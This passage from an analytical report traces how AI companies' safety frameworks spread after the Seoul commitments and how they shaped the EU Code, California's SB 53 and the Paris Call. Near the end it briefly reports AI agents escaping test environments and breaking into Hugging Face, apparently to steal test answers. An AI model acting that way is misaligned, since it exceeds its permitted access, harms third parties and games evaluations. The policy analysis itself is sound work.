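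Legal duties are a weaker explanation for the burst. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the EU's rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025 and enforcement began a year later. California's law took effect in January 2026. All seven frameworks from early 2025 came before both. Companies could anticipate the European rules, because a draft of the Code already called for a "Safety and Security Framework", as Pistillo noted in January 2025. But the Seoul promise fell due in February 2025, when no European duty to have a framework was yet in effect.

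The deadline is therefore the best explanation for why so many frameworks appeared together. Without the deadline, some of those companies would plausibly have had no framework by the end of 2025, but the evidence for that is much weaker.

### Whether rivals copied Anthropic

OpenAI published its safety framework within three months of Anthropic's. This timing fits Anthropic's claim to have encouraged OpenAI, but it fits equally well if OpenAI was responding to the British request or METR's essay. To choose between these explanations, a researcher would need to know when OpenAI started drafting and what its staff had read.

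The content of the later frameworks offers another test. METR recorded which elements each of the twelve contained in December 2025:

| Element | Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind | The nine companies that published after Seoul |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds for dangerous capabilities | 3 | 6 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 3 | 6 |
| Conditions for halting development | 3 | 5 |
| Tests designed to bring out a model's full abilities | 3 | 4 |
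| Protection of the model against theft | 3 | 8 |
| Safeguards on deployment | 3 | 9 |
| A process for updating the framework | 3 | 9 |

The elements shared by every company's framework are ones that almost any safety policy would contain. The elements that set the early frameworks apart, such as a promise to stop development under certain conditions, are less common in the later ones. If the later companies had simply adapted Anthropic's text, they would probably have kept more of these distinctive elements, unless they removed them on purpose.

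The Seoul commitments are also a shared source. They required companies to set thresholds for intolerable risk and to stop if they couldn't keep a model's risk below them. A company that had never read Anthropic's policy could have taken both ideas from the pledge it had signed. METR counted no capability thresholds for Naver, Cohere and Nvidia, though all three had signed.

The names suggest sources other than Anthropic. None of the other eleven companies called its document a responsible scaling policy. Five of the seven that published around the deadline used both "frontier" and "framework" in the title. Both words also appear in Google DeepMind's earlier title and in the Seoul text. Amazon's term "Critical Capability Thresholds" is close to Google DeepMind's "Critical Capability Levels". Microsoft rates risks as low, medium, high or critical, and OpenAI uses "medium", "high" and "critical".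 These are ordinary words, so each match is weak evidence by itself, but together the matches suggest that companies drew on several predecessors.

The framework most similar to Anthropic's is that of G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates. Stelling and colleagues quote both companies promising, in very similar words, to consult outside experts on assessments of capabilities and safeguards. Both also promise roughly yearly outside checks on whether they follow their frameworks, and both let staff report violations anonymously. Most of the other companies have few of these provisions. G42 may have worked from Anthropic's policy, or an adviser may have suggested the same provisions to both.

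Testing whether one company copied another's safety policy requires comparing the right versions. METR dates version 2.0 of Anthropic's policy to October 2024 and version 2.2 to May 2025. A company that published in February 2025 could have copied the October text. If a phrase in both companies' policies first appears in Anthropic's May version, Anthropic might have borrowed it.

METR is the most obvious shared adviser. Zhang and colleagues write that Anthropic developed its policy in collaboration with METR, and METR says it has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon on trial risk assessments. It also offers to help companies with their frameworks. Its involvement could explain why the same ideas appear in companies that never looked closely at each other's documents.

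But METR's template came too late to explain the burst. The *Example Safety and Security Framework* (2025) dates from August 2025, six months after the deadline, and even an older version used the third draft of the EU Code, from March. The earlier companies could only have used METR's essays, its comparisons of existing frameworks or its private advice.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, is another possible common source. Its members are OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, and it has published a list of what a framework should contain. All six members have a framework, compared with six of the other fourteen Seoul signatories. But the members are also some of the largest and most closely watched companies in the industry, so they might have published frameworks without the forum.

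Anthropic probably helped make frameworks normal by showing that a leading developer could publish one. Its rivals are much less likely to have copied the document itself, though G42 is the most plausible exception. METR may deserve as much credit as Anthropic for the idea.

### Whether companies weakened their promises together

Companies that copy each other's safety commitments may also copy each other's decisions to weaken them. Stelling and colleagues compared the old and new versions of two companies' frameworks that were revised during the study. Between February and August 2025, xAI changed "would" to "may" in many statements about its own actions and dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. Google DeepMind replaced several precise thresholds with vaguer ones in version 3.0. It also added a provision letting it consider how much risk a model adds compared with competitors'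 models when deciding whether to release the model.

Anthropic removed its promise to pause development unilaterally in February 2026, after xAI and Google DeepMind had made their changes. Its decision therefore can't have prompted theirs, though theirs may have influenced Anthropic. Zhang and colleagues report that Anthropic cited collective action problems, meaning that a company that stops alone may fall behind its rivals without making the world safer. Anthropic thus acknowledged that rivals' conduct mattered, but this doesn't show that it was responding to xAI's or Google DeepMind's new wording.

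Some frameworks openly make a company's obligations depend on what other developers do. An earlier version of Anthropic's policy allowed the company to lower its safeguards if competitors lacked equivalent ones, because its own contribution to the risk would then be small. Meta's highest threshold applies only if a model would "uniquely" make a catastrophic attack possible, so Meta's model could fall below it if another developer released a similar one. Under clauses like these, one company's decision can weaken another's obligations without any change to the text of either company's framework.

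It is too early to tell whether other companies have followed Anthropic. In December 2025, METR found conditions for halting development in the frameworks of seven others (OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, G42, Microsoft and Nvidia). Researchers can check which of them have since removed or softened those conditions. The Future of Life Institute found that several companies had published fuller frameworks by July 2026, which doesn't suggest a general retreat, although a fuller framework can still contain weaker commitments.

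California's SB 53 now lets the state fine a large developer for breaking its own framework, which gives companies a reason to promise less. If companies weakened their promises around the time the law took effect, the cause could be the new penalty rather than Anthropic's example. The penalty is a weaker explanation for xAI's August 2025 revision, because SB 53 had not yet passed, although xAI could have seen it coming.

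### From company practice to the Code and the statutes

The safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice requires companies to produce much the same document that some of them were already publishing. They must sort each major risk into tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. California's SB 53 requires large developers to describe the thresholds they use to judge whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, and allows those thresholds to have several tiers. METR lists both provisions alongside the capability thresholds in company frameworks.

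*Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared the Code's safety measures with company documents and, according to CSIS, found a great deal of alignment. The study came out in July 2025, the same month as the final Code. Seven companies had published their frameworks while the Code was being drafted, so the alignment can't show who copied whom. Only documents published before the drafts are good candidates for the Code's source, namely those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and perhaps Magic and Naver.

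#### Who wrote the Code

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) lists nine chairs and vice-chairs for the safety chapter. One of them, Markus Anderljung, had co-written the 2022 forecast of a Brussels effect for AI. Two others, Daniel Privitera and Marietje Schaake, worked with Bengio on the *International AI Safety Report*, which reviews company frameworks. These people knew the companies' policies well and didn't need to learn about them from lobbyists.

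Companies could also comment directly on the chapter, which went through several rounds of drafting with feedback from AI developers, civil society and independent experts, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. METR helped to create the companies' practices and provides technical assistance to the European AI Office, which oversees the Code, so some of those practices could have reached the Office through METR.

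Pistillo shows that the second draft went beyond the company frameworks by including several ideas that researchers had raised when criticizing them. It asked companies to identify the pathways by which a model could cause harm, to justify their risk tiers with scenarios, and to estimate when a model might reach each tier. The critics had complained that existing frameworks lacked pathways and scenarios, so the drafters are unlikely to have taken those from the companies. The basic structure seems to have come from company practice, and many of the additions from its critics.

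#### Which proposals survived

Companies can also shape a law by getting proposals removed. CSIS found that the strictest American bills failed, while more modest ones that mirror what companies already do became law. SB 1047 would have required companies to be able to fully shut down a model, but none of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York requires this. Legislators added a requirement for outside evaluation to SB 53 and later removed it, and New York dropped a similar requirement amid fierce opposition.

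If legislators start with many ideas and companies can block the expensive ones, the final law will resemble company practice even if nobody copied a company's document. Comparing only final texts would therefore exaggerate how much legislators borrowed. Comparing successive drafts would help distinguish borrowing, which should add clauses that resemble company frameworks, from blocking, which should remove clauses that don't. Illinois is a partial exception because it kept the requirement for an outside audit.

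#### Anthropic's proposal to legislators

In July 2025 Anthropic proposed a transparency law that would apply only to the largest developers and require them to publish a safety framework. CSIS says the proposal was explicitly meant to inform the debates on state bills.

The proposal came too late to shape New York's bill of June 2025, and the Code was practically finished by then. The proposal could have influenced California's SB 53, which legislators were still amending and did not pass until September. But SB 1047 had already included a requirement to publish a safety plan, and Governor Newsom's expert report had recommended transparency.

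The content also suggests that Anthropic's proposal played a limited role in SB 53. CSIS found security measures, such as protecting a model against theft, in all nine of the texts it compared except Anthropic's proposal, so SB 53 must have got them from somewhere else. The proposal more likely helped politically, because legislators could point out that a leading developer had publicly asked for this kind of law. The $500 million revenue threshold is also worth tracing, because SB 1047 and New York's original bill measured spending on computation instead. If the revenue test entered the Californian drafts only after July, Anthropic's focus on the largest developers might have prompted it.

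#### Who was anticipating whom

Regulators may have copied companies, or companies may have published frameworks because they expected regulators to require them. The order of events supports both explanations, at different times. Anthropic and OpenAI had frameworks in 2023, more than a year before the draft of the Code that Pistillo describes, so companies had tried the basic idea before it appeared in the Code and the state laws.

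Some supporters of voluntary commitments intended from the start for them to shape regulation. Zhang and colleagues cite the researcher Holden Karnofsky, who argued that companies could use such commitments to try out rules that governments might later adopt. A company that expects regulation also has a selfish reason to set its own rules first, since regulators may find it easier to adopt an existing practice than to invent a stricter one.

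By 2025 regulators were also influencing companies. METR based its template for companies mainly on the EU Code and secondarily on existing frameworks. The Future of Life Institute linked the fuller frameworks of 2026 to approaching American and European compliance deadlines. If a framework published in 2026 contains one of the Code's more unusual requirements, such as an estimate of when a model will reach the next risk tier, that requirement probably came from the Code.

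The document that SB 53 requires is called a "frontier AI framework". Meta had published its own Frontier AI Framework in early 2025. California may have borrowed the name, but all three words were common in the field, so the shared name is weak evidence that it did.

### The Paris Call as a forward test

Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), produced at a meeting France hosted on 9 November 2026, names the Seoul commitments as part of its groundwork. Researchers can test the effect of this pledge more carefully than they could with Seoul, because they can still choose which outcomes to measure and record companies' practices before the pledge has had much time to affect them.

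Researchers should first establish who signed, since official lists already differ. Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries and ten companies, and was open to new endorsements when published. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published a day later, lists nine countries, including Japan and the United Kingdom, but only nine companies. Sakana AI, a Japanese developer, is missing from the Dutch list. The Dutch and French versions also call for immediate results in verification, which the Canadian version does not mention.

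*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign. Although their absence is bad for the Call, it provides the comparison group that Seoul lacked, which makes it easier to test whether safety rules spread.

| Position before the Paris Call | Signed it | Not on the lists of 9 and 10 November |
|---|---|---|
| Signed at Seoul and had a framework by December 2025 | Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft, OpenAI | Amazon, G42, Google, Magic, Meta, Naver, Nvidia, xAI |
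| Signed at Seoul but had no framework by December 2025 | Mistral AI | 01.AI, IBM, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Samsung, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |
| Did not sign at Seoul | Black Forest Labs, Domyn, Hugging Face, Synthesia, and Sakana AI on one list | Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance, DeepSeek |

The top row offers the fairest comparison, since all twelve companies had signed at Seoul and published a framework.

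The outcome needs to be something that the Call asks for, that outsiders can observe and that no law already requires. Publishing a framework would be a poor choice, because California and the EU now ask for one. Three of the Call's other promises are more useful:

- Developers commit to mechanisms for shutting down their models, including during training and internal use. Researchers could check whether each company has published a description of how it would do this.
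- Developers commit to support evaluation by independent experts where appropriate. Researchers could check whether each company names an outside evaluator for its most capable new model.
- Signatories agree to publish evaluation results in a standard format and to create a shared public repository. Researchers could check whether the repository exists and which companies have contributed to it.

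The shutdown promise is the best of these to use as a test, because the recent American state laws don't require it. Outside evaluation is harder to interpret because the EU Code already calls for it, with exceptions, and Illinois's audit requirement starts in 2028.

The Call sets no date for any of this, so a burst of announcements before a deadline is unlikely. Researchers would have to choose their own date, such as 9 November 2027. They should also record now which companies already meet each condition. If Anthropic and OpenAI had published shutdown procedures before they signed, those procedures would be evidence of selection, not of the Call's effect.

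Suppose none of the twelve companies had published a shutdown procedure by November 2026. If all four signatories and two of the eight others published one within a year, a gap at least this large in the signatories' favour would arise by chance about 3 per cent of the time. If only three signatories and the same two others did, the figure would be 15 per cent. With so few companies, one company's decision could change the conclusion, so researchers should say in advance what they would count as a success.

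Selection could still mislead researchers, because companies chose whether to sign. Google may have stayed away because it disliked the shutdown promise or for reasons unrelated to safety, and researchers would expect different behavior from it in each case. Early interviews could help establish why companies signed or refused.

Influence between companies creates the opposite problem. If OpenAI publishes a shutdown procedure because it signed, and Google then publishes one in response, the two groups will look alike and the Call will seem to have had no effect. Exact publication dates and any passages in Google's document that match OpenAI's would help researchers recognise this.

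## Adoption on paper and changes in conduct

A company could pass the shutdown test proposed for the Paris Call by publishing a procedure that its engineers have never tried, in which case the document would have spread without the practice. Another company might publish a procedure that its engineers had already followed for years, in which case the pledge would have changed only the paperwork. Comparing texts and dates can't distinguish either case from one in which a pledge changed how a company works.

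### Decoupling

Sociologists call it decoupling when a government or organisation formally adopts a policy but doesn't change its behaviour to match. Human rights treaties are a well-studied example, since a government can easily ratify one and then ignore it. In *Human Rights in a Globalizing World*, Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui (2005) compared governments' treaty ratifications with their records of repression from 1976 to 1999. They concluded that governments often ratify for appearances, and that repression sometimes gets worse afterwards.

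Ratification can also be a poor guide to which governments already respect rights. In *International Human Rights Law and the Politics of Legitimation*, Hafner-Burton, Tsutsui and Meyer report that states with very bad records ratify at similar rates to states with good ones.

Empty promises can still have effects. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui argue that the growing legitimacy of human rights improved governments' conduct indirectly, through civil society. In *Mobilizing for Human Rights*, Simmons is more optimistic about the treaties themselves, finding from statistics and case studies that ratification leads to better practices on average. Simmons emphasizes the role of people with a stake in the rights more than pressure from other states.

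The disagreement is hard to resolve because governments choose when to ratify. A treaty will look harmful if a government ratifies it to deflect criticism of growing abuses, and effective if the government ratifies it during a reform already under way. The same problem arises with the companies that signed at Seoul.

### What companies did after promising the White House

Between July 2023 and July 2024, sixteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on testing, security and public information about AI. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has outsiders attack its models to find flaws. Two researchers scored every company on every indicator, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on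 76 per cent of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

Companies met 53.3 per cent of the indicators on average. OpenAI scored highest at 83.3 per cent and Apple lowest at 13.3 per cent, though Apple signed a year later than the first group.

The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0 per cent, and the eight that signed that September averaged 44.6 per cent. Wang and colleagues doubt that two extra months made the difference and suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. Inflection's score supports them, though one company is weak evidence. Inflection signed in July but didn't belong to the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body, and it scored 36.7 per cent, level with the lowest scores in the September group. The other six July signatories all belonged to the forum and averaged 74.4 per cent.

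Companies did best on marking AI-generated images and sound, with an average of 92.2 per cent. Half of them make no such models and met some of the indicators by default, but the other half still averaged 83.9 per cent. They did worst on protecting model weights, the files that someone would need to steal to copy a model. Eleven companies scored zero and the average was 17 per cent. (The paper's results section gives 22.9 per cent, but that can't be right if eleven companies scored zero and no company met all three indicators.)

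The scores on sharing information come closest to showing decoupling. All sixteen companies belonged to a forum for sharing safety information, because all had joined a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute. Seven belonged to a forum that demonstrably shared information about risks. Only two, OpenAI and Anthropic, had arrangements to share non-public information with the government.

A company that scores zero on a commitment may still have kept it. Except for the commitment on public reporting, the companies had not promised to publish what they did, and there are good reasons to keep some security measures secret. The method can also overstate compliance, because a company earns the point by describing a practice, whether or not its staff follow it.

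The study has no baseline either. The researchers searched for anything companies had done since the start of 2023, so a practice from that spring would count towards a promise made in July. The scores therefore measure what signatories disclosed, and can't show how much the promises changed what companies did.

### What companies left uncopied

Stelling and colleagues, most of whom work at the non-profit SaferAI, scored the twelve published safety frameworks from 0 to 100 per cent on each of 65 weighted criteria. They took the criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's framework had the highest overall score, at 34 per cent, and Cohere's the lowest, at 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent.

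Low scores are unsurprising when the standard comes from industries with decades more experience. A second calculation by Stelling and colleagues is better evidence of whether companies copy each other. They combined the best score that any company had achieved on each criterion into a hypothetical framework, which scored 54 per cent, three times the median. Most companies had not adopted the stronger measures, even though their rivals had already published them.

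What the frameworks do share is their general form. Ten of the twelve scored at least 50 per cent for explaining how the company decides whether to develop or release a model. Far fewer have the bodies that would keep such decisions honest:

- G42 scored 90 per cent for a committee of managers dedicated to AI risk, and nine companies scored zero.
- Anthropic scored 75 per cent for an executive responsible for its policy, and eight companies scored zero.
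- OpenAI and Naver each scored 90 per cent for oversight by the board, and nine companies scored 10 per cent or less.

Banks and nuclear operators have had similar arrangements for years, so AI companies didn't have to invent them. The gap between the combined framework and the median was widest in governance, where they scored 75 and 20 per cent, and narrowest in risk analysis, where they scored 39 and 17 per cent. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies are failing to adopt mature governance practices, whereas mature practices for risk analysis may not exist yet.

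The 54 per cent probably overstates what the companies failed to copy. Scoring involves judgement, so the highest of twelve scores will tend to be too high. SaferAI also helped to write G42's framework, which has the top score on several criteria, so SaferAI's advice may have matched what its researchers later looked for. (SaferAI may therefore be one source of the provisions that G42 shares with Anthropic.) A company may also have read a rival's stronger measure and rejected it, which would still be influence.

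All these scores rate promises rather than conduct. xAI released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the document that normally reports test results, although its framework committed it to sharing them. An earlier draft of that framework had set specific thresholds for dangerous capabilities, which Grok 4 exceeded on hacking tests. The final version, published in August 2025, left the thresholds out. The timing doesn't prove that xAI removed them because of Grok 4's results, but a researcher who assumes that safety documents influence a company's conduct should also check whether the company has changed the document to fit its conduct.

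Promises and conduct can also move in opposite directions. By July 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development, according to the Future of Life Institute's safety index, as reported in KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Yet in the same month OpenAI disclosed that it had paused an unreleased model after the model escaped a test environment and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub. Pausing one model is a much smaller step than pausing development, but anyone who studied only the written promises would have seen them weaken and missed the pause.

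### The first year of SB 53

California's SB 53 was supposed to tie companies' conduct to their safety documents. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, describes the approach behind the law, in which companies design their own safety practices and publish evidence for them, and government bodies check their claims.

The largest developers now have to publish a framework, but SB 53 prescribes no particular standards for the disclosures, according to a bill analysis from the California State Assembly. Developers have to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks. A published framework therefore shows what a company is prepared to be held to, which could be very little.

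Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argued that California had no systematic way to verify compliance and would depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's own suspicions. More publication wouldn't fully solve this because, as *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) points out, many of the details that would show whether a safeguard exists are confidential, and often should be.

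In the summer of 2026, during an internal test of hacking ability, OpenAI's AI agents exploited a software flaw, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They were apparently trying to steal the answers to the test. The San Francisco news site Mission Local reported that about 700 agents took part. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, a state emergency official said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. The law covers a short list of serious harms, and KQED reports that it expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

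The public learned of the attack because Hugging Face and OpenAI chose to disclose it. OpenAI then let outside researchers, including METR, investigate, but only for an 18-day period. The researchers agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how the company had responded. Anthropic and Meta later disclosed incidents of their own. Developers that disclosed nothing may have had no incidents, failed to notice them or kept them quiet.

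New York may have copied this gap when it took over California's definition of an incident.

Even the reports that companies must file are hard to see. Companies send them to the state's emergency office, and CalMatters (2025) reports that the public can't obtain them through records requests. Legislators and the governor can receive them, possibly with parts removed. The first public summary, anonymised and aggregated, is due from January 2027, according to the law firm ZwillGen. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the August hearing, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

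When the counts do appear, they will be easy to misread. The number of reports is roughly

reports = incidents × share noticed × share covered by the law × share reported

If a state has 40 incidents in a year, its law covers 10 per cent of them, and companies notice and report every covered incident, the state will receive 4 reports. If incidents then fall by half to 20 but a new law covers 60 per cent of them, the state will receive 12 reports, three times as many.

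In November 2026, California recommended wider incident reporting, government safety standards and mandatory independent testing (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). If legislators agree, anyone comparing the years before and after the change will need to count incidents under one fixed definition.

### Measuring a change in practice

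A study of whether safety practices had really spread would record the same few things about each company before and after it adopted a framework or came under a law:

| Conduct | What to record | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Tests run | Share of new models that outsiders tested before release, and how much access they had | More capable models may get more testing anyway |
| Releases delayed | Planned and actual dates, with the reason for each delay | A shortage of computing power can look like caution |
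| Security changes | Number of staff who can reach model weights, and results of simulated break-ins | Companies may strengthen security to protect trade secrets |
| Incidents reported | All incidents under a fixed definition, including those during tests | Better monitoring finds more incidents |

The researchers would then compare this change with the one at companies that had not adopted the rule. Suppose outside testing rises from 30 to 60 per cent of new models at companies that signed a pledge, and from 20 to 40 per cent at companies that did not. The pledge's estimated effect is the difference between the 30-point and 20-point increases, or 10 percentage points. This estimate assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the pledge, which is doubtful if the signatories were already planning more tests. Several years of earlier data would help to show whether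 testing had been changing by similar amounts in both groups before the pledge.

Delays are the only kind of conduct in the table that researchers have already measured on a large scale. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, by the research organisation GovAI, covers 375 model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. The companies released 11 per cent of them later in the EU than in the United States, or not at all, and the figure for Britain was 7 per cent. GovAI used public sources to judge the main reason in each of 68 cases and attributed 56 to regulation, mostly data protection law. It found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed any releases, but the Act's duties for general-purpose models had applied for only the last ten months of the data, and nobody could yet enforce them.

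GovAI's method would miss the delays that matter most for safety frameworks, because if a company held back a dangerous model everywhere, its American and European release dates would still match. Finding such a delay requires the company's internal schedule, or at least a record of what it had told customers to expect.

Public documents can supply part of a baseline. In November 2025, for example, the Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) found no information on an incident reporting framework at OpenAI. Researchers can compare that finding with what the company has published since SB 53 took effect. They should keep dated copies, because companies can revise frameworks without announcing it, as *Silent Revision* (2026) discusses.

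Checking whether security and internal testing have changed requires access to private records. Auditors could review those records and publish totals without exposing the details. But the yearly audits in Illinois will begin only after the companies have adopted their frameworks, so a baseline from before adoption would have to come from records the companies already hold.
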